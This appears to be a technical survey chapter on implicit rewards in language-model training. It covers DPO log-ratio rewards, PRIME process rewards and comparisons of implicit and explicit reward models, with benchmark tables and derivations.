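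In practice, PPO often shortens the sum of rewards, replacing distant rewards with its value network's estimates. Dense scores can then help more because they provide some information immediately. A fair test would compare dense scores with sparse rewards, using equally good value networks for both.

### Step scores from right and wrong answers

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, but labelling every step of a solution takes a lot of work. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, continues the solution several times from each step and counts how many continuations reach the correct answer. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations.

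Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model that has seen only whole solutions marked right or wrong. They write the reward as r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) and fit it to the marks. For any prefix s, average the ratio over the reference model's completions:

Σ π_ref(rest|s) × π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) = π_θ(s)/π_ref(s) × Σ π_θ(rest|s) = π_θ(s)/π_ref(s)

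The last sum is one because probabilities add up to one. Taking β times the logarithm of both sides gives

β log( π_θ(s)/π_ref(s) ) = β log E[ exp(r_θ(y)/β) ]

where E is the average over the completions. The left side is the prefix's score, and the right side is its soft value under the reward r_θ. A step's score is the change in this quantity. The proof uses no preferences, no optimal policy and no particular loss, so the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones.

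The identity makes the scores internally consistent, whereas an ordinary reward model's score for half a solution need not agree with its scores for the ways the solution might end. But r_θ is the model's own estimate, so the identity doesn't make a step score accurate. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the soft value lies between the average and the maximum of r_θ over the completions, and take this to suggest that it is more accurate than Math-Shepherd's estimates. But the bounds are computed from the same r_θ, so they would hold even if r_θ were wrong.

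Yuan and colleagues trained scorers based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested the scorers by best-of-N sampling on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and rated each solution by its worst step. The scorers did better than six existing reward models and reimplementations of two automatic methods, one of which was Math-Shepherd. Collecting the data for Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on outcomes. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the scorers further.

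Two of their other findings fit the theory less well. When they built the scorer from a model that had already had preference training, they could drop the reference model and use the trained model's log-probabilities alone with little or no loss of accuracy, although the identity requires the log-ratio between the two models.

Their best scorers also did not get better at solving problems. Under the implicit reward, a trained model's own responses must score at least as high on average as the reference model's. If that reward tracked correctness for both models' responses, one would expect the trained model to solve more problems. Only the weakest scorer, trained with a loss called KTO, did so. Poor coverage is a likely explanation, since the score may work on solutions the reference model writes but fail on those the trained model is more likely to write.

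### PRIME, step by step

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought these step scores into reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, keeps three copies of the starting model. One is the policy π_θ, one is a reward model π_φ, and the third stays frozen as the reference. For each problem the policy writes K solutions (four in the main experiments), and a checker gives each an outcome reward r_o(y). In mathematics this is 1 or 0, and in programming it is the fraction of tests that the code passes. PRIME then drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy and scores every remaining token:

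r_φ(y_t) = β log( π_φ(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) )

The reward model learns from the same solutions. Its loss for each one is

−r_o(y) log σ(r_φ(y)) − (1 − r_o(y)) log(1 − σ(r_φ(y)))

where r_φ(y) is the sum of the token scores. Gradient descent changes the reward model's parameters in the direction

β ( r_o(y) − σ(r_φ(y)) ) ∇ log π_φ(y|x)

The factor in front is the same for every token of a solution, so the reward model gets no direct information about which step was wrong and can learn this only by generalising across many solutions. At the start, π_φ equals π_ref, so every token score is zero and only the outcome reward affects the policy.

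The policy update needs an advantage for each token. PRIME subtracts from each token score the average token score of the other K − 1 solutions, which we can call b, and adds up the results from that token to the end. It then adds the outcome reward minus the other solutions' average outcome:

A_t = Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) ( r_φ(y_k) − b ) + r_o(y) − (average r_o of the others)

For example, suppose two of four solutions are correct, and we want the token advantages for a correct solution with four tokens. The other three solutions have average token scores of 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so b is −0.05. Their average outcome is 1/3, so the outcome term is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The table sets γ to 1 and uses larger scores than real tokens would probably have.

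| Token | Score | Score minus b | Sum to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

PPO's clipped loss then raises each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, while limiting how far one update can go. The second token has a negative score but a larger advantage than the fourth, because it gets credit for the good token after it. Subtracting b at every token also affects length. Here b is negative, so each additional token adds 0.05 to the total.

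The reward model's form limits its scores, because the average of exp(r_φ/β) over the reference model's solutions must equal one. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average score of its correct solutions can't exceed β log 2, which is 0.035 at the β of 0.05 that Cui and colleagues use. The reward model would then give a typical correct solution at most a 51% chance of being right, though it can still give wrong ones very low scores. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can't reach zero, but argue that the resulting offset cancels between solutions to the same problem. Replacing the loss with DPO's made almost no difference, with average test scores of 32.4 and 32.3.

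### What PRIME gained, and from what

The main experiment started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. The averages below cover seven benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
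| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

The 15.1% figure in the abstract is the difference between 43.9 and 28.8, and ordinary reinforcement learning might also have achieved most of that gain. PRIME gained 4.1 points over outcome rewards at the same number of steps. It reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, and although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, it was about twice as fast overall. The advantage held in a run of 800 steps (3.7%) and with 16 solutions per problem (4.4%).

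Individual scores are noisy. AIME 2024, one of the seven benchmarks, has 30 problems, so a single problem moves the overall average by about half a point. The gain was also smaller with REINFORCE (1.8 points) and GRPO (1.7 points), although it was 3.6 points with PPO.

Cui and colleagues compared four advantages for the same token in an ablation that helps to show where the gain comes from. If v_φ(s) is the sum of the token scores up to state s, then with no discounting and no b, the scores from s to the end add up to r_φ(y) − v_φ(s).

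| Advantage | Average score after 240 steps |
|---|---|
| r_o(y) | 36.0 |
| r_o(y) minus a separate value network's estimate | 35.8 |
| r_o(y) − v_φ(s) | 36.6 |
| r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − v_φ(s) | 37.8 |

They conclude that implicit scores work better as rewards than as values. But the last two rows differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a solution and so can't identify a bad step. Adding it may help by rewarding solutions that score highly as a whole under the reward model. It may also help by matching the scales, since v_φ(s) predicts r_φ(y) and is a poor baseline for r_o(y) alone. A run that used r_o(y) + r_φ(y) with no prefix term would show how much the token scores contribute.

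Cui and colleagues also describe the process reward as potential shaping, but shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential is the same at the end of every solution. In PRIME the final potential is r_φ(y), which varies between solutions, so the policy in effect maximises r_o(y) + r_φ(y) and can gain by exploiting the reward model even if the checker is perfect. This fits their finding that the reward model has to keep learning. When they trained one in advance and froze it, its accuracy fell as the policy changed, and the policy performed worse.

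However, a more accurate reward model did not reliably help. Updating the model before scoring each batch raised its accuracy but left training rewards about the same. Reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

VinePPO gives a dense signal without using log-ratios. It estimates the value of a partial solution by continuing it several times and averaging the results. In a 96-step comparison with a smaller model, VinePPO reached 18.4% on MATH-500 and PRIME 18.8%, a difference of two problems. The log-ratio's clear advantage here was speed, as PRIME took 1.2 hours and VinePPO 13.9.

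Very little in PRIME depends on inverse reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues set the policy's KL penalty to zero and note in an appendix that their process reward does not derive from the optimal policy of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. PRIME requires only the averaging identity, which turns a reward for complete solutions into consistent scores for prefixes.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a rival method called PURE uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum, because sums compound the errors in imperfect step rewards and let a model exploit a few steps with wrongly high scores. This objection to sums is weaker for log-ratios, because the outcome labels directly train their total but not the individual scores. It still applies if the total is wrong.

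*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act in several steps, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. It states that PRIME works only with binary outcomes, but PRIME's reward for programming tasks is a fraction. The randomness in an environment's replies, described in the previous section, is a harder problem for agents because the log-ratios will include some of it as credit.

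### Learning token values from a known reward

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use the relation between policies and values to solve the forward problem, with a reward model already given. They write the Q-function as

Q(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s)

where V comes from an extra output on the language model. (Their Q-function leaves out the reference probability, unlike that of Rafailov and colleagues.) Training samples responses from the current policy and moves Q(s,a) towards an estimate of the reward still to come, by least squares. This also trains the policy, because the policy is part of Q. If every token in a state turns out better than expected, V must absorb the surprise, since the probabilities can't all rise. If one token does better than the others, its probability goes up.

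A Q-function with random initial values would discard everything the model learned in earlier training. This form avoids that because the policy starts as the fine-tuned model, so every log-ratio starts at zero and only V has to be learned from scratch. Brown and colleagues also prove that their updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping.

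They tested the method on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using Pythia-1B. It did about as well as PPO on the penalised reward, with the same compute per update, and won more often when a language model compared the responses. Since the penalised reward was about equal, the higher win rate must reflect qualities that the reward model missed, so it isn't evidence of better optimisation.

### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

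Supervised fine-tuning also yields an implicit reward, and three projects have tried to use it. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with inverse soft Q-learning, which supplements the usual likelihood loss with a term linking the values of successive states. The likelihood loss alone leaves those values unconstrained, so the added term restricts the reward. They reported more varied output at the same level of task performance. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that the usual loss does nothing to keep the policy near its starting point, and recommends a lower learning rate. That change improved the models, but a developer could find it by trial and error, without recovering a reward.

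*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes the most direct use of the reward. It scores tokens by comparing the fine-tuned model with a baseline model, continues training with reinforcement learning on these scores, and reports better instruction following than fine-tuning alone. By the same calculation as for DICE, maximising a model's own log-ratio, starting from that model, pushes it further in the direction fine-tuning had already moved it. This can help if fine-tuning stopped too early, but it adds no information about what the demonstrators wanted.

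### How stable are the token scores?

If DPO's token scores measure how much each token contributes, they should become more stable as training proceeds. The 33.6% overlap in the previous section was for the token weights that *Se-DPO*, from August 2026, learns with a small added network. DPO's own scores were more stable. *Se-DPO* also trained a small model with ordinary DPO, and 56% of the tokens whose scores were in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth at the end.

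A large score may also reflect noise rather than a token's importance. Scores varied most between checkpoints at positions where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Earlier work had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks.

Se-DPO multiplies each token's score in the DPO loss by a weight that depends on the size of the score and the reference model's uncertainty, and it keeps updating these weights during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, and the length-corrected win rate from 38.2% to 47.4%. When the weights were calculated once and then frozen, the uncorrected win rate was only 41.2%. The researchers conclude that credit has to change as the model changes. But the frozen weights came from the end of a warm-up lasting about 4% of training, when the scores had barely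 formed. Testing frozen weights from a finished DPO model would show whether frozen weights do worse because they go out of date or because these ones were calculated too early.

But on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that includes reasoning and mathematics, the same model's average rating fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9 with Se-DPO. The weights also break DPO's derivation, as the researchers acknowledge, because the normalising terms no longer cancel when tokens have different weights. Se-DPO's best results, like TreeBoN's, come from a weighted score that differs from the one the theory defines.

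## 2024 and 2025: how well the implicit reward ranks unseen responses

Labelling new samples with an implicit reward works only if the reward can rank responses that nobody has compared. If DPO infers the annotators' reward, its implicit reward should rank responses about as accurately as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. Researchers usually test this by counting how often the preferred response in a held-out pair gets the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

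Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, tested more than 80 models on 2,985 response pairs covering chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. Tülu 2, a DPO model with 70 billion parameters, came tenth among open models with an overall score of 76.1. An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 83.6, and the top model scored 89.0. The DPO models' scores were also uneven across categories. One Qwen chat model scored 70.2% on the trick questions, higher than nearly all the leading explicit models, but only 57.3% on ordinary chat.

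The benchmark also included about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, most of them labelled by people. Tülu 2 scored 52.8% on these pairs, barely better than guessing, while the leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had been trained on data from the same sources, but the larger Starling model had not, and it still scored 71.4%.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the reward's form, because the models differed in size, training data and starting point. The scores also depend on the reference model. Accuracy fell to about chance when Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but wrong reference, and some developers don't document which one they trained with. The scores are also dated, and models score about 20 points lower on average on the benchmark's harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

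### Training both rewards on the same comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed most of these differences. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward from each of three language models, using one of three preference datasets at a time. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows the rewards' accuracies, averaged over the three training sets.

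| Starting model | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

Neither type of reward had a clear lead on familiar data, where the explicit reward won 52% of the experiments. On the five unfamiliar datasets, it won over 90%. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The 90% figure seems to be based on accuracy averaged over the five datasets. On individual datasets, the implicit reward was ahead in four of Gemma-2B's 15 comparisons, though never by much more than a percentage point.

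The unfamiliar datasets mix new prompts with new kinds of response, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, but had a different language model answer them and GPT-4 judge the answers. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

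The choice of reward also affected training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B model write eight responses to each new prompt. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and trained the model on these pairs with DPO again, for two rounds. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with pairs chosen using the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both runs started from the same model, so the new samples alone can't explain most of the larger gain. The result comes from one small model, but it provides the comparison with an explicit reward needed to evaluate self-labelling methods such as DICE.

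### How one update changes other scores

The gap is surprising because the two rewards can share a starting model, a dataset and a loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated its cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* In a test on graph problems, an implicit reward model ranked answers almost perfectly although it could not produce a correct one. They therefore argue that the gap does not arise because the model must also learn to write good responses. They derive their own explanation from how training on one comparison changes the scores of other responses.

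A language model reads text and produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state at the end of the response by a trained vector u:

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y)

To keep the algebra simple, suppose training changes u but leaves the hidden states fixed. One gradient step on a comparison, with learning rate η, adds ηg( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ) to u, where g = σ( r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w) ) is the weight of the comparison. The score of any other response y′ to a prompt x′ therefore changes by

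ηg h(x′,y′) · ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) )

The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the winner's than to the loser's. The words affect the score only through the hidden states, which tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner should also score higher.

For an implicit reward, the trained part is the output matrix, which turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Every token of the new response now interacts with every token of the two training responses. Suppose the new response has token a at some point, where the model's next-token probabilities are p, and a training response has token b at a point where they are q. The gradient of log p(a) with respect to the matrix is the vector (e_a − p) times the hidden state, where e_a has a 1 for token a and 0 elsewhere. The two tokens therefore contribute the similarity of their hidden states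 multiplied by

ρ = (e_a − p) · (e_b − q) = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_t p(t) q(t)

For a small step, the new response's reward changes by the sum of these contributions for the winner minus the sum for the loser, all multiplied by ηgβ².

If the tokens match, ρ is positive, and similar hidden states raise the reward as before. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, especially when each token was likely in the other's place. Suppose p gives "yes" 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and another word 0.2, while q gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the training response has "yes" and the new one has "certainly", ρ is −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.4, or −0.3. The more similar the hidden states are, the more this pair of tokens lowers the paraphrase's reward. For a paraphrase of the losing response, the sign reverses, so its reward can rise.

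The difference is easy to see with single-word answers. Suppose "yes" is preferred to "no" in a comparison, and the model gives the four possible answers the probabilities below. For the explicit reward, suppose that hidden states have length one, and that their similarity is 0.9 between the two words for agreement, 0.9 between the two for disagreement, and zero between a word for agreement and a word for disagreement. Each column of changes has its own units.

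| Answer | Probability before | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| no (rejected) | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| certainly | 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward learns to prefer "certainly" to "nope" without having seen either. The implicit reward lowers both by the same amount. Training changes only the rows of the output matrix for "yes" and "no", so the other two words lose probability only because the total must stay at one. (If "no" had started out more likely than "yes", both would have gained.)

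### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

Theorem 2 generalizes this example. It assumes that hidden states stay fixed, that every training response is a single token, that both kinds of reward can fit the training comparisons perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test set contains only single-token responses that never appear in training.

Under these conditions both rewards reach perfect accuracy on the training set. On the test set, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step, however good the hidden states are, because the difference between two unseen tokens' rewards remains zero and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right. The explicit reward's test accuracy depends on the hidden states. Gradient descent on the logistic loss turns u towards the direction that separates winners from losers in the training set by the widest margin, so the explicit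 reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly.

The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. With thousands of long training responses, few tokens in the test set would be new, and real training also changes the hidden states. The theorem therefore can't predict how large the gap will be. In the theorem, the difficulty comes from new wording rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li had proved, under similar conditions, that implicit rewards can generalise to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

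### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues tested the explanation with all the parameters free to change, using short statements that a person might agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The training data covered 80 statements and always labelled the agreeing response as preferred. The test included 40 new statements and reworded responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

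| Responses | Statements | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Original | New | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reworded | Training | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | New | 1.000 | 0.019 |

These are averages over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three runs each. An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing. The implicit reward had learned to rank agreement higher in the original words, but it almost always ranked disagreement higher in the new ones. Adjusting the learning rate or β didn't change this result.

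The figure is less extreme than it looks, because there were only two reworded ways to agree and two to disagree. If a model gives "I lean toward" a higher score than "My response would be", it will get nearly every statement wrong. The experiment shows that a complete reversal can happen and that an explicit reward trained on the same comparisons can avoid it, but not how often reversals occur in ordinary text.

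### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to math problems. Both kinds fitted more than 99% of the training pairs.

For the UltraFeedback models, the "token-level shift" tests used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, keeping their meaning. The "domain shift" tests used mathematics and code. For the RewardMATH models, the token-level test was RewardBench's mathematics set, and the domain tests were chat and code. The margin in the table is the average absolute difference between the scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

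| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.667 | 1.035 |
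| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

Razin and colleagues count the wider margins as a further advantage of explicit rewards, because small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning. But the margin includes pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. In the last row, the explicit reward has the wider margin even though its rankings are no better than chance.

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one on reworded chat responses, but by about the same margin as before the rewording. On paraphrases, accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit reward. On French translations, it fell by 10.7 points for the explicit reward and only 3.0 for the implicit reward, although a translation shares far fewer tokens with the training data than an English paraphrase does. Razin and colleagues suggest that even the ordinary test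 set resembles a token-level shift, since its responses express familiar kinds of content in new words. That could explain why the implicit reward is less accurate before any rewording, but not why it loses less accuracy in French.

Training set size may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained on far more UltraFeedback pairs than Razin and colleagues did, and found a gap of less than 3 points on that dataset for all three models, compared with Razin and colleagues' 10.6. If the implicit reward is less accurate on unfamiliar wording, training on more comparisons should help because less of the wording will be unfamiliar.

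Two further checks suggest that the form of the reward is responsible. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap remained when the explicit reward averaged the hidden states over the whole response, and when the implicit reward left out the reference model. Razin and colleagues also tried a third kind of reward, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when shown a response and asked whether it is correct. This reward was 71.4% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66.6% under token-level shift, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. The implicit reward therefore does worse because it scores a response by the probabilities of the response's own words, not simply because it uses a language model's probabilities.

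### Where the implicit reward does better

After training on chat, the implicit reward was on average 10 points more accurate under domain shift, but the results, given here as percentages, vary widely between test sets.

| Test set | Trained on chat, explicit | Trained on chat, implicit | Trained on maths, explicit | Trained on maths, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
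| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The two largest gaps, one in each direction, are both on RewardBench's mathematics set. The correct solutions in that set are reference answers written by people, and the incorrect ones come from a language model, so a reward can score well by distinguishing human writing from model writing. This weakens both the evidence for the implicit reward after training on chat and the evidence against it after training on mathematics.

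The advantage on code is smaller but appears after both kinds of training. In many of these pairs, the correct and faulty programs differ by only one or two tokens. The tokens before the first difference have the same log-ratios in both programs and cancel, so the implicit reward's ranking depends only on the tokens from that point on. An explicit reward has to detect the fault from a single summary of the whole program.

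The implicit reward may also reflect what the model learned about code before preference training. As with the altered Reddit summaries, bugs may get low scores only because they are unlikely tokens. Lambert and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ranked responses by the DPO model's probabilities alone, without the reference model. Safety scores fell by 10 to 49 points for 14 models, while their reasoning scores, which include these code and mathematics pairs, fell by at most 1.6 points and in some cases rose. Scoring the pairs with the starting model would show how much of the ability was there before preference training.

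The implicit reward also does better on the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which compares DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same four preference datasets. In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses and put subtle errors into the worse one.

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
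| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

More than half of the prompts are about mathematics or code, so this fits the domain-shift result. The reference model clearly helped here, perhaps because the pairs mix short and long responses and a longer response nearly always has a lower raw probability.

When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was 83.0% accurate on RewardBench's reasoning category and the implicit reward 71.7%, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found on pairs from the same source. When Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. The implicit reward can generalise better to a new domain, but nobody has shown when it will.

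### Is the log-ratio an inferred human preference?

DPO's derivation shows that a log-ratio can represent the annotators' reward, but it doesn't show which reward a network will learn from a few thousand comparisons. In the agreement experiment, two rewards fitted every training comparison but ranked the reworded responses in opposite orders. The form of the model determined which one the network learned.

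Calling the log-ratio an inferred preference is therefore reasonable for responses similar to those in the training pairs. Lin and colleagues found it about as accurate as an explicit reward on such responses. For other responses, the log-ratio extrapolates and can depend on wording in ways the annotators' preferences probably don't. An explicit reward extrapolates too, and it also lost accuracy on paraphrases. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so the preference inferred from that dataset isn't a human one.

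A DPO model can answer well even when its log-ratio ranks responses badly. It needs only one good wording, so if it says "yes", it doesn't matter that "certainly" has become less likely. A reward has to score both wordings highly. The risk of bad rankings is greatest when the log-ratio scores text from another model, as in TreeBoN, but scoring only the model's own samples doesn't fully remove it. In Lin and colleagues' repeated DPO training, the samples came from the model being trained, and the explicit reward still selected better pairs than the log-ratio did.

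## 2025: why online training does better if the objectives are equivalent

Many developers use online training, in which a language model learns from its own samples and a reward model scores them. Offline methods such as DPO use only a fixed set of comparisons. Online training usually gives better results, even if the reward model has learned from the same comparisons that DPO would use. This is hard to explain if the two approaches have the same optimum. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states this puzzle as a theorem and tests several explanations for it.

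### Why a reward model should add nothing

A reward model depends only on the comparisons and the model it started from, and so do the labels it gives to new samples. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, those labels can't contain more information about the annotators than the comparisons do.

RLHF and DPO also have the same optimum if the reward model can express the implicit rewards of the policies that the language model can express, and no others. Fitting the reward model and running DPO are then the same maximum-likelihood problem. Since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, the second stage of RLHF returns the policy that DPO found.

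Swamy and colleagues prove this first for a version with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. Their reward class leaves out the reference probabilities, so for the version with a reference policy they must also assume that the language model can express the best unrestricted policies.

They prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a 2024 method, trains a model to prefer each demonstration to one of the model's own samples. With a linear loss, the samples make no difference on average, because

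Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = 0

The expected update is therefore the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

If several policies fit the comparisons equally well, the equivalence theorem for preferences shows only that both methods have the same set of solutions, so they can still reach different ones. In the earlier example where annotators never saw response C, this set included policies with almost any probability for C. The information argument has a similar limit, since it concerns what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons. Extra computation could still help a real learner without adding information, just as working out the best move in chess is useful even though the rules already determine it.

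### Earlier evidence from PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) claimed in Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can produce minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies minimise it too. In their example, the reference probabilities of three responses are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only label ranks the first response above the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because the reference model gives the third response zero probability.

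The example depends on that exact zero, which a language model's softmax doesn't produce. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. RLHF then reaches the same policy if the reward model scores the third response 6.1β above the first and the second response's reward falls without limit, as the one-sided label allows. The comparisons don't rule this out, and at β = 0.1 the difference between the first and third rewards is only 0.61. So with realistic reference models, the question is again which solution each method finds.

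Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty kept PPO from doing the same.

They then compared the methods on larger tasks. Iterated DPO labels new samples from the model and trains on them again.

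| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

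On HH-RLHF, iterated DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's advantage there seems to come from new samples rather than from PPO itself. On SafeRLHF, new samples made the model safer but no more helpful.

The programming results are less relevant to the puzzle because PPO's reward on these tasks came from running the code on test cases, not from a learned reward model. DPO scored zero, with output that Xu and colleagues describe as meaningless code, which also looks more like a failed training run than a shortage of data. PPO failed too before its settings were tuned. With a small batch and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the rate before training.

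### The same loss on different data

Comparing DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the training data, so Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as DPO and learned from the same human comparisons, but had one extra linear layer.

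For the online runs, the current policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model ranked them. The highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO, with the policy that wrote them as the reference. The policy generated all its samples in one batch before training, so "online" here means a single round. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prepared for a 2026 conference, gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

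| Training after supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. A single run on 600 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the advantage is probably real, but the order of the last two rows for the larger model could easily be due to chance.

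Swamy and colleagues emphasise that only the training data changed, but it changed in several ways at once. The model being trained wrote the new responses, each pair contrasted the best and worst of 25 samples, and a consistent scorer replaced annotators who disagree with each other. Any of these changes could make training easier without adding information about people's preferences.

### Explanations that fell short

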